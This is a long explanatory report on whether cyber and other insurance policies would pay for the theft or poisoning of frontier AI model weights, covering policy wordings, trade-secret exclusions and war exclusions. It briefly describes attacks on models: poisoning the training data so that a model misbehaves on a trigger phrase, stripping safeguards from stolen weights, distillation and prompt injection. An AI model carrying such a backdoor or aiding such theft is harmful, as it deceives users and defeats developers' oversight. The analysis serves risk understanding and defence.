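# Can insurance cover the theft or compromise of frontier AI models?

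## What is lost when a frontier AI model is stolen, and how does insurance work?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies, or labs, build them. The main product is a set of very large files containing the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so labs guard them against thieves and saboteurs. Like other companies, labs can also buy insurance against computer crime, but it is much less clear that such insurance could cover the harm caused by the theft of a frontier model. Most of that harm might fall on people who have nothing to do with the lab, and it might far exceed what any insurer would agree to pay.

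### Theft and compromise

A report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) explains why a thief would target the weights before anything else a lab owns. Training needs huge amounts of data, expertise and computing power. It reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The weights contain the result of all that spending. A thief who has them needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may reveal. The thief also escapes supervision, because the lab can refuse requests and close accounts only when people use the model through the lab's own computers.

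Weight theft means copying a model's weights without authorisation. Compromise means altering a model without authorisation, or taking over the systems that train or run it. For example, an intruder might add poisoned data to the training set so that the finished model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. The lab's own model works as before after a theft, but it may not after a compromise, and customers may rely on it for months before anyone finds out. The same intruder can do both. RAND analysed only theft, so its findings about attackers apply to compromise only by analogy.

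Theft of a model's weights differs from theft of a van in ways that matter to an insurer. The lab loses exclusive possession of the model and any control over what others do with the stolen copy. But it still has the model, so it has not lost what it spent on training and, unlike the van's owner, does not have to buy a replacement.

The police can't recover the stolen copy either. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly; it cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has noted that developers are less able to monitor use and misuse when people run a model on their own machines. Legal demands to take a stolen model down can still help, because large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators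 can be served with such demands. This might stop a company from openly selling access to a stolen model, but it would do little against an intelligence agency with its own data centres.

The lab may also never learn of the theft, and it cannot claim for a loss it has not discovered. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most skilled and persistent groups last for years before discovery. Bulk copying of frontier weights is easier to spot than the theft of a document, however, because the weights fill terabytes of storage. Insurers also cannot learn from thefts that nobody reports, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

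### Who bears the loss, and who causes it

Insurers divide cyber losses by who suffers them, and *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) sorts typical policies the same way. First-party losses are the insured company's own. For a lab, they would include the cost of hiring investigators and rebuilding systems the intruder had touched, as well as income lost to anyone selling a cheap copy of the model. Third-party losses are those that other people suffer and for which the insured company is legally liable. For example, if the intruder also took confidential records that a hospital had uploaded, the hospital could sue the lab.

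Social harm is all the harm to anyone, whether or not somebody is liable for it or insured against it. It includes the lab's own loss and its liabilities, plus harm for which nobody can claim compensation. Suppose a criminal gang strips the safeguards from a stolen model and uses it to write software that shuts down water utilities in a dozen countries. A household without water has no contract with the lab, probably cannot show which model wrote the software, and will get nothing from the gang. The lab's loss can also be large when the harm to the public is small, for example if a rival quietly uses stolen weights to save on research.

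Much therefore depends on who the thief is. RAND sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", according to the people, time and money behind them. The first level is one person with some security training, a few days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional working alone for several weeks with $10,000. The third covers crime syndicates with about ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. It also covers insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and skill for an attack but already have access to sensitive systems. A robust defence costs about the same against either group. The fourth level is a standard operation by a leading cyber power, with about 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and the legal cover of a state. The top countries can run more than 100 of these a year. The fifth is a state's top-priority operation,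 with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the same five levels when it extended the scheme from weights to the research know-how behind them. The scale ranks attackers by their means but doesn't give the yearly odds of a theft, which an insurer would want.

### How insurance works

*AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* (Hammond and Shapiro, 1986) describes insurance in its simplest form as a way to spread victims' losses over a whole group, with each member paying the average cost. This payment is the premium, and the sharing is called pooling. Pooling works because the group's total loss is more predictable, relative to its size, than any one member's loss. Suppose 100 firms each face a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, independently of one another. On average the group has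 one loss a year, but a year with none or three would not be surprising, because the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is also about one loss. With 10,000 such firms, the average rises to 100 losses a year but the standard deviation rises only to about 10, so the spread relative to the average falls to a tenth of what it was.

*Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) describes the insurance company's paradox, in which an insurer takes on other people's uncertainty and usually becomes more stable the more of it it accepts, provided that the risks are sufficiently independent and the premiums adequate. The idea is old, and the Talmud describes it among donkey drivers on caravans. Because there are only a handful of frontier labs, an insurer that covers one has to rely on the unrelated risks in its books for this stability.

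A hypothetical lab can illustrate the remaining terms. Its figures are invented and are not estimates for any real lab. The lab spent $1 billion training its best model, and it buys $300 million of cover above a $10 million retention. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights. A theft has a 5% chance of causing $50 billion of social harm.

The retention is the first part of a loss, which the lab bears itself. The limit, here $300 million, is the most the insurers will pay. On a covered loss of $200 million, the lab bears $10 million and the insurers pay $190 million. On a covered loss of $400 million, the insurers pay $300 million and the lab bears the other $100 million. A single insurer may not want to insure one company for that much, so a broker can stack several policies into a tower, in which one insurer covers the first $50 million above the retention, another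 covers the next $50 million, and so on.

Insurers can buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser describe the standard "excess-of-loss" contract, in which the first insurer keeps the small losses and the reinsurer takes the large ones. Reinsurance lets small companies accept large risks, as Berliner noted, but each further round of spreading the risk costs money and eventually isn't worth it. Cutler and Zeckhauser also warn that a big enough catastrophe could exceed what the whole reinsurance industry can pay.

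The basic price of cover has three parts:

**premium = expected insured loss + expenses + cost of capital**

The expected insured loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by the average amount the insurer would pay on one. For the invented lab, it is at most 2% of $300 million, or $6 million a year, if every theft uses up the whole cover. Expenses are the cost of assessing the buyer, selling the policy and handling claims.

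The price must also cover the cost of capital. In most years the insurers pay nothing, but in a bad year they may owe $300 million. They must therefore keep money in reserve, and the investors who supply it want a return. If the insurers had to hold the full $300 million for this one lab, and investors wanted 8% (another invented figure), the capital alone would cost $24 million a year, four times the expected loss. An insurer with many unrelated risks can hold far less for each, because they are unlikely to all cause losses at once. Biener and colleagues give two reasons for adding a safety margin to the price: losses fluctuate by chance, and the insurer's estimates may be wrong. For a risk as new as model theft, the second could add more to the price, because an insurer that cannot tell whether the true chance is 0.5% or 6% will charge extra for that uncertainty.

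This formula leaves out most social harm. Only harm that the lab is liable for and the policy covers, up to its limit, can affect the premium. For the invented lab, the expected social harm from the catastrophic case is 2% × 5% × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. That is more than eight times the highest possible expected insured loss.

Insurance can also change how the buyer behaves. Hammond and Shapiro describe moral hazard as a policyholder having less reason to avoid a loss because of the cover, with arson as the extreme case. A well-insured lab might put off an expensive security upgrade. The $10 million retention discourages this, although it may matter little to a company that spends $1 billion on one model. Even an uninsured lab has too little financial reason to prevent social harm, because it would not have to pay for most of that harm.

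Adverse selection arises before a policy is signed, because buyers often know more about their own risk than the insurer does. The riskiest buyers have the most to gain from a policy at an average price. Safer buyers may then leave, and in the worst case the insurer fails. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in six countries. Firms that used generative AI more, or had already suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for cover, which they took as a possible sign of adverse selection. This is weak evidence, because people with more to lose generally want more insurance, and that does no damage as long as the insurer can see the difference and charge for it.

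### Which risks can insurers take on?

The usual checklist comes from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book on the limits of insurability, and accounts differ on how many criteria it has. Hammond and Shapiro, writing four years after the book, counted nine, and so did Biener and colleagues and Jia and colleagues. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, counted eight, because their list leaves out legal restrictions on what insurers may cover. Nine is the better-supported number. Leung and colleagues then condensed their list into six criteria, which are easier to apply to model theft:

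1. Random loss. The loss must be a matter of chance for the policyholder. A burglar acts on purpose, but the burglary is still an accident from the householder's side.
2. Assessable probability and size. The insurer must be able to estimate how often losses will happen and what they will cost.
3. Independent losses. If one policyholder's loss tends to come with everyone else's, pooling stops working.
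4. A bounded maximum. The largest possible loss must be one that the insurer can survive.
5. An affordable premium. Some price must exist that covers the insurer's costs and that the buyer is still willing to pay.
6. No intentional act by the insured, and no serious moral hazard. Insider theft is awkward here, since the thief works for the policyholder without acting on its behalf.

The drawback of the shorter list is that it omits legal restrictions and includes public policy mainly within its last criterion. It would therefore not reflect, for example, a law that forbade insurers to reimburse a ransom for stolen weights.

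These are matters of degree, and the judgments depend on the risk. Biener and colleagues studied 994 cyber losses from a database covering 1971 to 2009. They saw serious problems with linked losses, scarce data and unequal information, but thought the maximum loss was manageable. The largest case, money laundering through a branch of the Bank of China, came to about $13 billion, and a policy with a $50 million limit would have covered 92% of the cases in full. Ten years later, Jia and colleagues, including Eling, who also co-wrote the earlier study, listed the maximum loss among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI.

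As noted earlier, limits protect insurers, and they do so for model theft as for any other risk. A limit caps what the insurer pays, however much harm falls outside the policy. If the theft from the invented lab causes $50 billion of harm, the insurers owe at most $300 million, the same as they would owe on a covered loss of $310 million. The cover can therefore meet the fourth criterion and still leave more than 99% of the harm uninsured.

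## Would a cyber policy pay for stolen or altered model weights?

A policy's limit matters only if its wording covers the loss. Wordings differ between insurers, and a frontier lab's broker would negotiate changes to any standard form, but the standard forms show where that negotiation starts. Tokio Marine HCC's *Cyberguard Plus Policy* (2026), a British form for businesses in general, is a useful example because it is recent and contains most of the coverage cyber insurers usually sell. Chubb (2019) is an older American form, useful for comparison where the two differ.

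### What the policy promises

Much of the cover depends on a "Security Breach", which the British form defines to include "unauthorised access to, or unauthorised use of" the insured company's computer system. Someone who breaks in and copies or alters the weights has plainly done this. Insider theft is less clear, because a researcher who copies files they are allowed to open has authorised access. The lab would have to argue that the copying was an unauthorised use. The form also excludes dishonest acts by an insured person, but an employee counts as one only while acting within the scope of their duties, and the exclusion doesn't apply to anyone who took no part, so it probably wouldn't bar the lab's claim for insider theft.

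The timing rules suit weight theft fairly well, because an intruder can go unnoticed for months or longer. First-party cover applies to events that an executive first discovers during the policy year, even if the intruder got in long before. This doesn't apply if an executive knew of the problem, or should have known, before a date set in the policy. The lab must also report the event within 60 days of discovering it.

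The first promise is to pay for incident response. The insurer covers lawyers, publicity advisers, notices to the people affected, and forensic investigators who establish the "source and scope" of the breach. With the insurer's consent, the lab can also claim for advice on preventing another breach. Both theft and alteration trigger this cover, unless an exclusion applies. After a theft, the investigators mainly have to find out what left the network. After an alteration, someone also has to check whether the model still behaves as it should, and an insurer might object that searching for a hidden trigger phrase is product testing rather than part of the investigation.

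Data restoration coverage could pay for altered weights but not for stolen ones, because a theft leaves the lab's own copy unchanged. The insurer pays to "replace, recreate or restore" data to its state just before the incident, and the form defines data broadly enough to include weights. Restoring altered weights from a clean backup would be cheap, but if the intruder poisoned the training data early on, every later version is suspect and the lab may have to train the model again. The covered expenses include research costs and "machine time", which for a frontier model could mean hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, although the drafters presumably had smaller jobs in mind.

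However, a "System Failure" must have caused the damage to the data. The form defines this as an unplanned outage or a degradation of service, and a hidden trigger phrase may produce neither. A deliberate shutdown to contain a breach also counts as a system failure, but if the lab shut the model down after discovering the alteration, the shutdown could not have caused it. The lab would have to argue that a poisoned model is itself a degraded service. Even if it won, the cover would last only 12 months from the discovery of the failure.

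Chubb's form is easier to trigger, because any failure of network security is enough, but it covers less. The lab must rebuild the data from written or matching electronic records, and it cannot claim the cost to "research and develop Digital Data, including Trade Secrets". Restoring a backup meets these terms, but a new training run probably doesn't. Beazley, another large cyber insurer, excludes the value of lost data that isn't restored from its data recovery cover.

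Business interruption cover pays for lost profit and continuing costs, such as payroll, while a system is down. Copying files doesn't take a system down, so a theft triggers this cover only if the lab stops its service to contain the breach. An alteration is more likely to lead to a shutdown, since the lab can hardly keep selling a model it doesn't trust. The cover starts after a waiting period. Under the British form, it can run for up to 30 days after the repair to give business time to recover. Chubb caps the whole period at 60 days, which may be too short for retraining. Neither form covers sales the lab loses to cheap copies a year later, because by then its own system is working normally.

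A related clause in the Tokio Marine HCC form covers profit lost because of media reports about a breach. The lab can claim the lost profit if customers leave because they read that it was hacked, but not if they leave because a website offers the same model at a tenth of the price. Both might happen in the same month, and the lab must provide "clear evidence" that the covered event directly caused the loss.

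Extortion cover is the part of a cyber policy that best fits weight theft. It covers threats to publish the lab's "confidential or proprietary information, including intellectual property", which would include a gang's threat to post the weights online. It also covers threats to corrupt the lab's systems, such as by altering the model. The insurer pays the ransom if it has agreed beforehand and the lab has made reasonable efforts to tell the police. However, the gang can keep a copy of the weights and leak them even after it is paid. The cover also doesn't help if the thief wants to use the weights quietly and makes no demand.

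Finally, security and privacy liability cover pays damages and legal costs when outsiders sue the lab for failing to prevent a breach. If the intruder took a hospital's confidential records along with the weights, the hospital's lawsuit would be an ordinary claim under this cover. The form protects "Private Information", meaning personal data and other companies' secrets in the lab's care, and that definition does not include the lab's own weights.

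An alteration leads to different lawsuits, possibly from many customers at once. If a poisoned coding model slips malicious code into customers' software, the lab could argue that its cover for failing to stop malicious code from spreading out of its systems applies. If the model only gives bad advice, the lab would face an exclusion for professional services and would need technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers faulty technology products and services. The cyber form also excludes bodily injury and damage to physical property. Much of the harm criminals might later do with a stolen model would therefore not be covered, even if a court held the lab liable.

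### The trade-secret exclusion

One exclusion could remove most of the first-party cover for theft. The Tokio Marine HCC form excludes any event that involves "in any way" the "theft, copying, display or publication" of a trade secret. The exclusion doesn't apply to lawsuits that accuse the lab of failing to prevent such a theft, but it does apply to the lab's own losses. Read literally, it means the insurer would not even have to pay for investigators after a weight theft.

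The weights of a closed model almost certainly count as a trade secret. Chubb defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't have it, and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A lab could argue that its weights were not a trade secret, but that would undermine its own lawsuit against the thief.

Reading the exclusion literally conflicts with the extortion clause. An insurer that expressly covers threats to publish intellectual property can hardly refuse every such claim because it involves a trade secret. This is a good argument for covering the ransom, but a weaker one for covering the investigators' bills and the shutdown, because the clauses on those losses do not mention the insured company's own secrets. Chubb's exclusion is narrower and mainly concerns misappropriation by the insured company itself, so a lab with that policy could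 probably recover its response costs.

The British exclusion does not mention alteration, so cover remains if an intruder poisons a model without copying it. If the intruder also takes a copy, the insurer has grounds to refuse the whole first-party claim.

Even without the exclusion, the lab would not be paid for the weights. The British form bars "the economic or market value" of data from business interruption claims, and Chubb bars it from data recovery claims. These clauses also apply to customer lists and chemical formulas, so the gap in cover for stolen secrets has little to do with AI.

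### What would the insurer be paying for?

Insurers have a practical reason to leave out the value of the weights, since there is no agreed way to measure it. The invented lab's $1 billion training bill is easy to verify, but the lab would not have to pay it again after a theft.

Lost profit is closer to the real harm but much harder to prove. Suppose the lab expected to earn $600 million from the model before a better one replaced it, and stolen copies take a tenth of that. To claim the $60 million, the lab would have to show how many customers went to the copies and how many would have left anyway. If an intelligence agency stole the weights and never sold access to them, the lost profit might be zero.

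The remaining way to measure the loss is by market price. Labs rarely sell the weights of their best models, so there are few sales to compare. The price would also depend on secrecy, since a rival might pay $300 million for an exclusive copy and nothing for one that anybody can download. Depending on the measure used, the same theft therefore cost the lab $1 billion, $300 million, $60 million or nothing, and the lab knows far more than its insurer about which figure is most accurate.

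Insurers of paintings avoid disputes over value by agreeing on one in advance. But a lab whose model was insured for an agreed $1 billion could collect the money after a theft and keep selling the model. In some cases the lab would come out ahead, which creates a moral hazard.

Specialist intellectual-property insurance does not obviously fill the gap. The catalogue of 26 insurance products and exclusions compiled by Leung and colleagues includes one such product, from Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC. It helps defend a company accused of using someone else's intellectual property, whereas a lab whose weights are stolen has had its own property taken. The catalogue lists no limit for this product, but it lists limits for two specialist AI liability policies, $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Both policies pay what a company owes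 to others, and even the larger limit is only 5% of what the invented lab spent on training.

Labs already struggle to insure against intellectual property lawsuits, a more familiar risk. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

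### Copying without breaking in

In distillation, someone asks a model a very large number of questions through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. This is not weight theft, because the weights never leave the lab and the copy is not exact. The lab can still lose some of the customers it would lose to weight theft, and it is unclear whether using a public interface this way counts as "unauthorised".

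Distillation through an ordinary account looks like authorised access, because the distiller has permission to use the service and the lab's system answers as the lab designed it to. But the definition also includes unauthorised use, and a lab's terms may forbid customers from training competing models on its answers. The lab's case is stronger if the distiller opened accounts under false names, since Chubb's definition of a malicious act includes "fraudulent" access. It is stronger still if the distiller used stolen passwords, which the British form expressly mentions. If a paying customer merely ignored the terms, that looks more like a contract dispute. Leung and colleagues likewise treat it as an open question whether prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks a model with hidden instructions, is "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

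Winning this argument would gain the lab little, because distillation damages no data, interrupts no service and exposes no customer records. The lab might recover the cost of investigating suspicious accounts, but it would get nothing for the lost business.

Criminals also steal account keys, the codes that let a company's software use a paid AI service, and run up bills in the company's name. The Tokio Marine HCC form covers something close to this as "Utilities Fraud", which includes misuse of computing power and cloud services. The insurer pays the extra charges on the provider's bill if the contract bases charges on usage. But the misuse must take place on the victim's own computer system, which for this clause excludes systems run by outside providers. A thief with a stolen key may send work straight to the AI company's machines without touching the victim's system again, so the policy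 might not pay.

Utilities fraud shares a sublimit with telephone hacking, and both also fall under a combined cap on cyber crime. The specimen leaves these amounts blank. Coalition's *US cyber policy form* gives a sample limit of $1 million for extortion, data restoration and several other losses, with a $2,500 retention, but those figures are for a small business. The AI company whose service the thief used may never be paid for the computing, and cyber crime cover excludes "unrealised profit".

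### What the rest of the market offers

Two studies from 2026 examined many more policies, although neither addressed weight theft directly. For RAND, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read the forms that US insurers file with state regulators, along with incident databases, lawsuits and state laws. According to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and the largest group, which does neither. The insurance industry calls this last position silent cover, because a claim depends on wording that predates the risk. RAND believes silence keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely.

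RAND identified the excluding insurers directly from filings but inferred the silent group by elimination. The filings also come from the admitted market, made up of insurers that each state licenses and supervises, where RAND found no standalone AI policies. Insurers sell several of the specialist AI products outside that market, so the filings are a better guide to the coverage an ordinary business has than to what a frontier lab could negotiate.

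The incidents and lawsuits that RAND examined have little to do with theft. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or improper training by developers, and 599 of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. RAND lists security vulnerabilities among its six root causes of AI losses, but an insurer trying to price weight theft would find few precedents in these cases.

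Leung and colleagues examined what insurers publicly offer for each of 55 threats. Three people independently coded each threat against each of 26 products, 1,430 pairs in all, and found a public position for only 461. Of those, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded. The coders relied largely on marketing material and did not study the contracts, so Leung and colleagues treat the affirmative share as an upper bound.

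The matrix has no row for the theft of weights. The nearest is "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers, as in distillation. The matrix codes coverage for this as affirmative under ordinary cyber insurance, technology errors and omissions insurance, and AI products from Armilla, AIUC, Coalition and Vouch. The code for cyber insurance seems generous compared with the Tokio Marine HCC wording. A cyber insurer may well pay when someone else sues over an extracted model, but the code doesn't establish that it would pay for the lab's own lost business.

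Insurers seem more willing to cover damage to a model than the loss of its secrecy, as one would expect if secrecy is hard to insure because secrets are hard to value. Data poisoning has eight affirmative codes, among the most of any threat in the matrix. Hinton also describes an endorsement (an addition to a standard policy) from the insurer AXA XL that covers poisoned training data for companies that develop their own AI.

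### The new AI exclusions

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) caused by generative AI. Hinton notes that Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions.

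These exclusions attach to general liability policies and do not change a cyber policy. They can still matter to a lab because its cyber policy excludes injuries and damaged property, which are usually claimed under general liability insurance. If the lab's general liability insurer adopts the Verisk wording, the lab might have no cover under either policy for a lawsuit over physical harm involving a stolen model.

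The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion than Verisk's. Its form PC 51380 excludes claims arising from the use, development or deployment of AI, and from what a company says about its AI. The form applies to directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary insurance, and a separate filing deals with general liability and other lines. Leung and colleagues judged that the Berkley exclusion removes cover for 39 of their 55 threats, including model extraction, compared with three for the Verisk forms. They counted only what Verisk's public wording directly captured, and expect the Verisk forms to exclude more in practice. A frontier lab with the Berkley exclusion would lose nearly all its cover, including cover for its directors if shareholders sued them over a theft, whereas an ordinary company would lose cover for only one part of its business.

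*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found more insurers preparing to follow. Brokers are less keen. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that the chief executive of Marsh, one of the largest brokers, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions.

Sources disagree about whether silent policies are a problem in the meantime. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, an AIUC study put more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure in conventional policies that do not mention AI, and described the risks as largely unpriced. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in that conclusion, although the study's co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are less concerned because,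 in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they conclude that silent policies already cover AI liability. They expect explicit AI cover to grow like cyber insurance, which grew from tiny beginnings to $16.6 billion a year in the US.

Optimism about coverage is reasonable for liability, but it does not help much with a lab's own loss from a theft. Cyber forms explicitly exclude stolen trade secrets, and the exclusion applies to a model as much as to a recipe for paint.

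### The invented lab makes a claim

Suppose a criminal group copies the invented lab's $1 billion model, along with some customers' records. Because the group has no link to a state, the war and state-attack exclusions do not apply. The lab pays a ransom with its insurers' consent, but the group sells the model anyway. The lab has $300 million of cover above a $10 million retention, under the Tokio Marine HCC wording. All the amounts below are invented, and no sublimit reduces the payout.

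The third column reflects the assumption that the trade-secret exclusion removes only the value of the weights from coverage. The fourth reflects a literal reading, under which the exclusion removes all the lab's own losses.

| Loss | Amount ($ million) | Covered, narrow reading | Covered, literal reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investigators, lawyers and publicity advice | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Notices and support for people whose records the group took | 3 | 3 | 0 |
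| Advice on preventing another breach | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Profit lost in a shutdown, after the waiting period | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Ransom | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Restoring the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers' lawsuits over the stolen records | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sales lost to cheap copies | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 540 | 140 | 60 |
| Retention | | −10 | −10 |
| Insurers pay | | 130 | 50 |

The insurers pay $130 million, or 24% of the lab's loss, on the narrow reading. They pay $50 million, or 9%, on the literal reading, or $70 million if the lab wins its argument about the ransom. The table deducts one retention, but an insurer might deduct two, one for the lab's own losses and another for the lawsuits. The table omits the $1 billion training cost because the lab still has the model, and the lost sales already include the value of keeping it secret.

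Doubling the lab's tower to $600 million would not increase the payout in either case, because the largest loss is a kind the policy does not cover.

Suppose instead that the group poisons the model and copies nothing. The trade-secret exclusion no longer applies. There is no ransom and no one to notify, but retraining costs $250 million in computing. If the insurers accept that a poisoned model is a system failure, the covered loss is $307 million: $250 million for retraining, $40 million for the shutdown and $17 million for investigation and advice. After the retention, they would owe $297 million, nearly the whole tower, before any customer lawsuits. An insurer that foresaw this would probably insist on a much lower sublimit for data restoration.

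## Do war and state-attack exclusions apply to model theft?

In the invented lab's claim, the thieves had no link to a state. If a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights, the insurers would probably have turned first to the policy's exclusion for war and state attacks. These exclusions vary so much that the lab would get nothing under one standard clause but could recover almost as much under another as if a gang had stolen them.

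### Why insurers exclude war

Insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for insuring large and unusual risks, began to exclude war from marine policies in the eighteenth century. A New Jersey court gave two reasons for war exclusions in a 1992 case about Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces used in Vietnam. Insurers base premiums on civilian accidents and deaths, which are a poor guide to losses in battle, and the dangers of war are so great that many insurers don't want the risk. Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* dates London's standard war exclusion clause, NMA 464, to 1938. The clause does not mention computers.

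As with war, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of a state cyberattack, and one attack can damage thousands of companies at once. Quiet theft of a model is less like war, because states spy on companies in peacetime and copying one lab's weights doesn't stop any other policyholder's business.

### NotPetya and the old clauses

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to at least 64 countries. Intruders had hidden it in updates to M.E.Doc, a program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. It encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, but left the computers unusable. The broker Ryan Specialty's *Attribution* (2026) puts the worldwide damage at an estimated $10 billion and notes that the US and British governments blamed Russia's military intelligence agency.

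The NotPetya malware entered the drug company Merck's network through a server in its Ukrainian office. It infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, which covered corrupted data as well as physical damage. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. They conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" included anything a government did out of ill will.

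In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected this argument. It held that the exclusion required military action, because courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the policyholder's favour. The earlier cases in which courts had applied such clauses involved actual fighting. In one, a milk plant near Saigon burned down after a military aircraft dropped a flare. The trial judge had also said that insurers knew states were hacking companies and had not changed their policy wording.

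The judges did not decide whether Russia was responsible, because Merck would have won either way. They also declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. Eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million at that stage. The insurers settled in January 2024, just before a hearing in the state's supreme court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reported that the terms were confidential.

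Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NotPetya damaged 1,700 of the company's servers and 24,000 of its laptops, and that Mondelez claimed more than $100 million. The exclusion, which Masters (2022) reproduces, used the same "hostile or warlike action" phrase. The two companies settled in October 2022, on the day their trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*), so the case produced no ruling.

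Merck's victory would help a lab whose policy still has the old wording, since spies copying files is even less like warfare than NotPetya was. But the ruling binds few courts, and lawyers disagree about whether it was right. The law firm Kennedys, in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, argued that the trial judge had read the word "traditional" into the exclusion and ignored the meaning of "hostile". Simmons & Simmons, in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), thinks an English court might well decide differently, and notes that many insurers outside Lloyd's still use wording close to NMA 464.

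An English ruling from July 2026 shows how broadly that older wording can apply. In September 2022, saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. In *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A*, Moulder (2026) dismissed the operator's claim because the policy excluded damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by" war. According to Wikborg Rein's *Commercial Court upholds war exclusion in Nord Stream pipeline sabotage insurance claim* (2026), the judge held that the war in Ukraine only had to be a noticeable contributing factor, not the main cause. The experts agreed that the culprit was Russia, the United States or Ukraine, possibly Ukrainians acting without their government. The judge found a link to the war in each case, so the court did not have to decide who was responsible.

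An insurer could try the same argument after a model theft, but it would rarely work. There would have to be a war that helped explain the theft, and every plausible thief would have to be connected to that war. A criminal gang or a disgruntled employee is usually a plausible thief too. The operator may also appeal, so the ruling might not be final.

### Lloyd's rewrites the exclusion

Insurers began replacing the old clauses before either NotPetya dispute ended. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that manage Lloyd's syndicates, published four model exclusions for cyber policies, numbered LMA 5564 to 5567. *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* explains that the LMA drafted four to give syndicates and their customers a choice.

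Lloyd's set a minimum standard in Market Bulletin Y5381 of August 2022. From March 2023, every standalone cyber policy at Lloyd's had to exclude losses from war, unless a separate clause already did so. Each policy also had to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its "security capabilities". It had to specify whether it covered computers outside the affected state and how the parties would attribute an attack to a state.

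The LMA revised its clauses in January 2023. Each now has an A version with rules on attribution and a B version without them. The four clauses work as follows:

- No. 1 (LMA 5564A) excludes every cyber operation by a state, however little harm it does.
- No. 2 (LMA 5565A) excludes operations that form part of a war or have a major effect on a state, and sets a lower limit for all other state operations.
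- No. 3 (LMA 5566A) excludes the same major operations as No. 2, but leaves the others insured up to the policy's normal limit.
- No. 4 (LMA 5567A) is like No. 3, but restores cover for computers outside the affected state.

The 2021 text of the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* leaves the lower limit on cover for state operations blank for the insurer to fill in. If nobody fills it in, the policy covers no state operations.

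Lloyd's tightened its supervision in another bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), which sorts clauses into types. Clause No. 1 is Type 1, Nos. 2 and 3 are Type 2, and No. 4 is Type 3. Type 5 clauses test whether a state responded with force and whether the attack broadly affected infrastructure, instead of whether the attack impaired a state. Since January 2025, syndicates have had to use a separate, explicit grant of cover to insure cyberattacks in a conventional war.

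Many insurers and brokers have drafted their own versions of the war exclusion. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists dozens, including a Type 2 and a Type 3 clause from Tokio Marine HCC and a Type 5 form from Chubb. The choice of clause is therefore negotiable, and a frontier lab's broker should treat it as one of the most important choices in the policy.

### Does copying count as a cyber operation?

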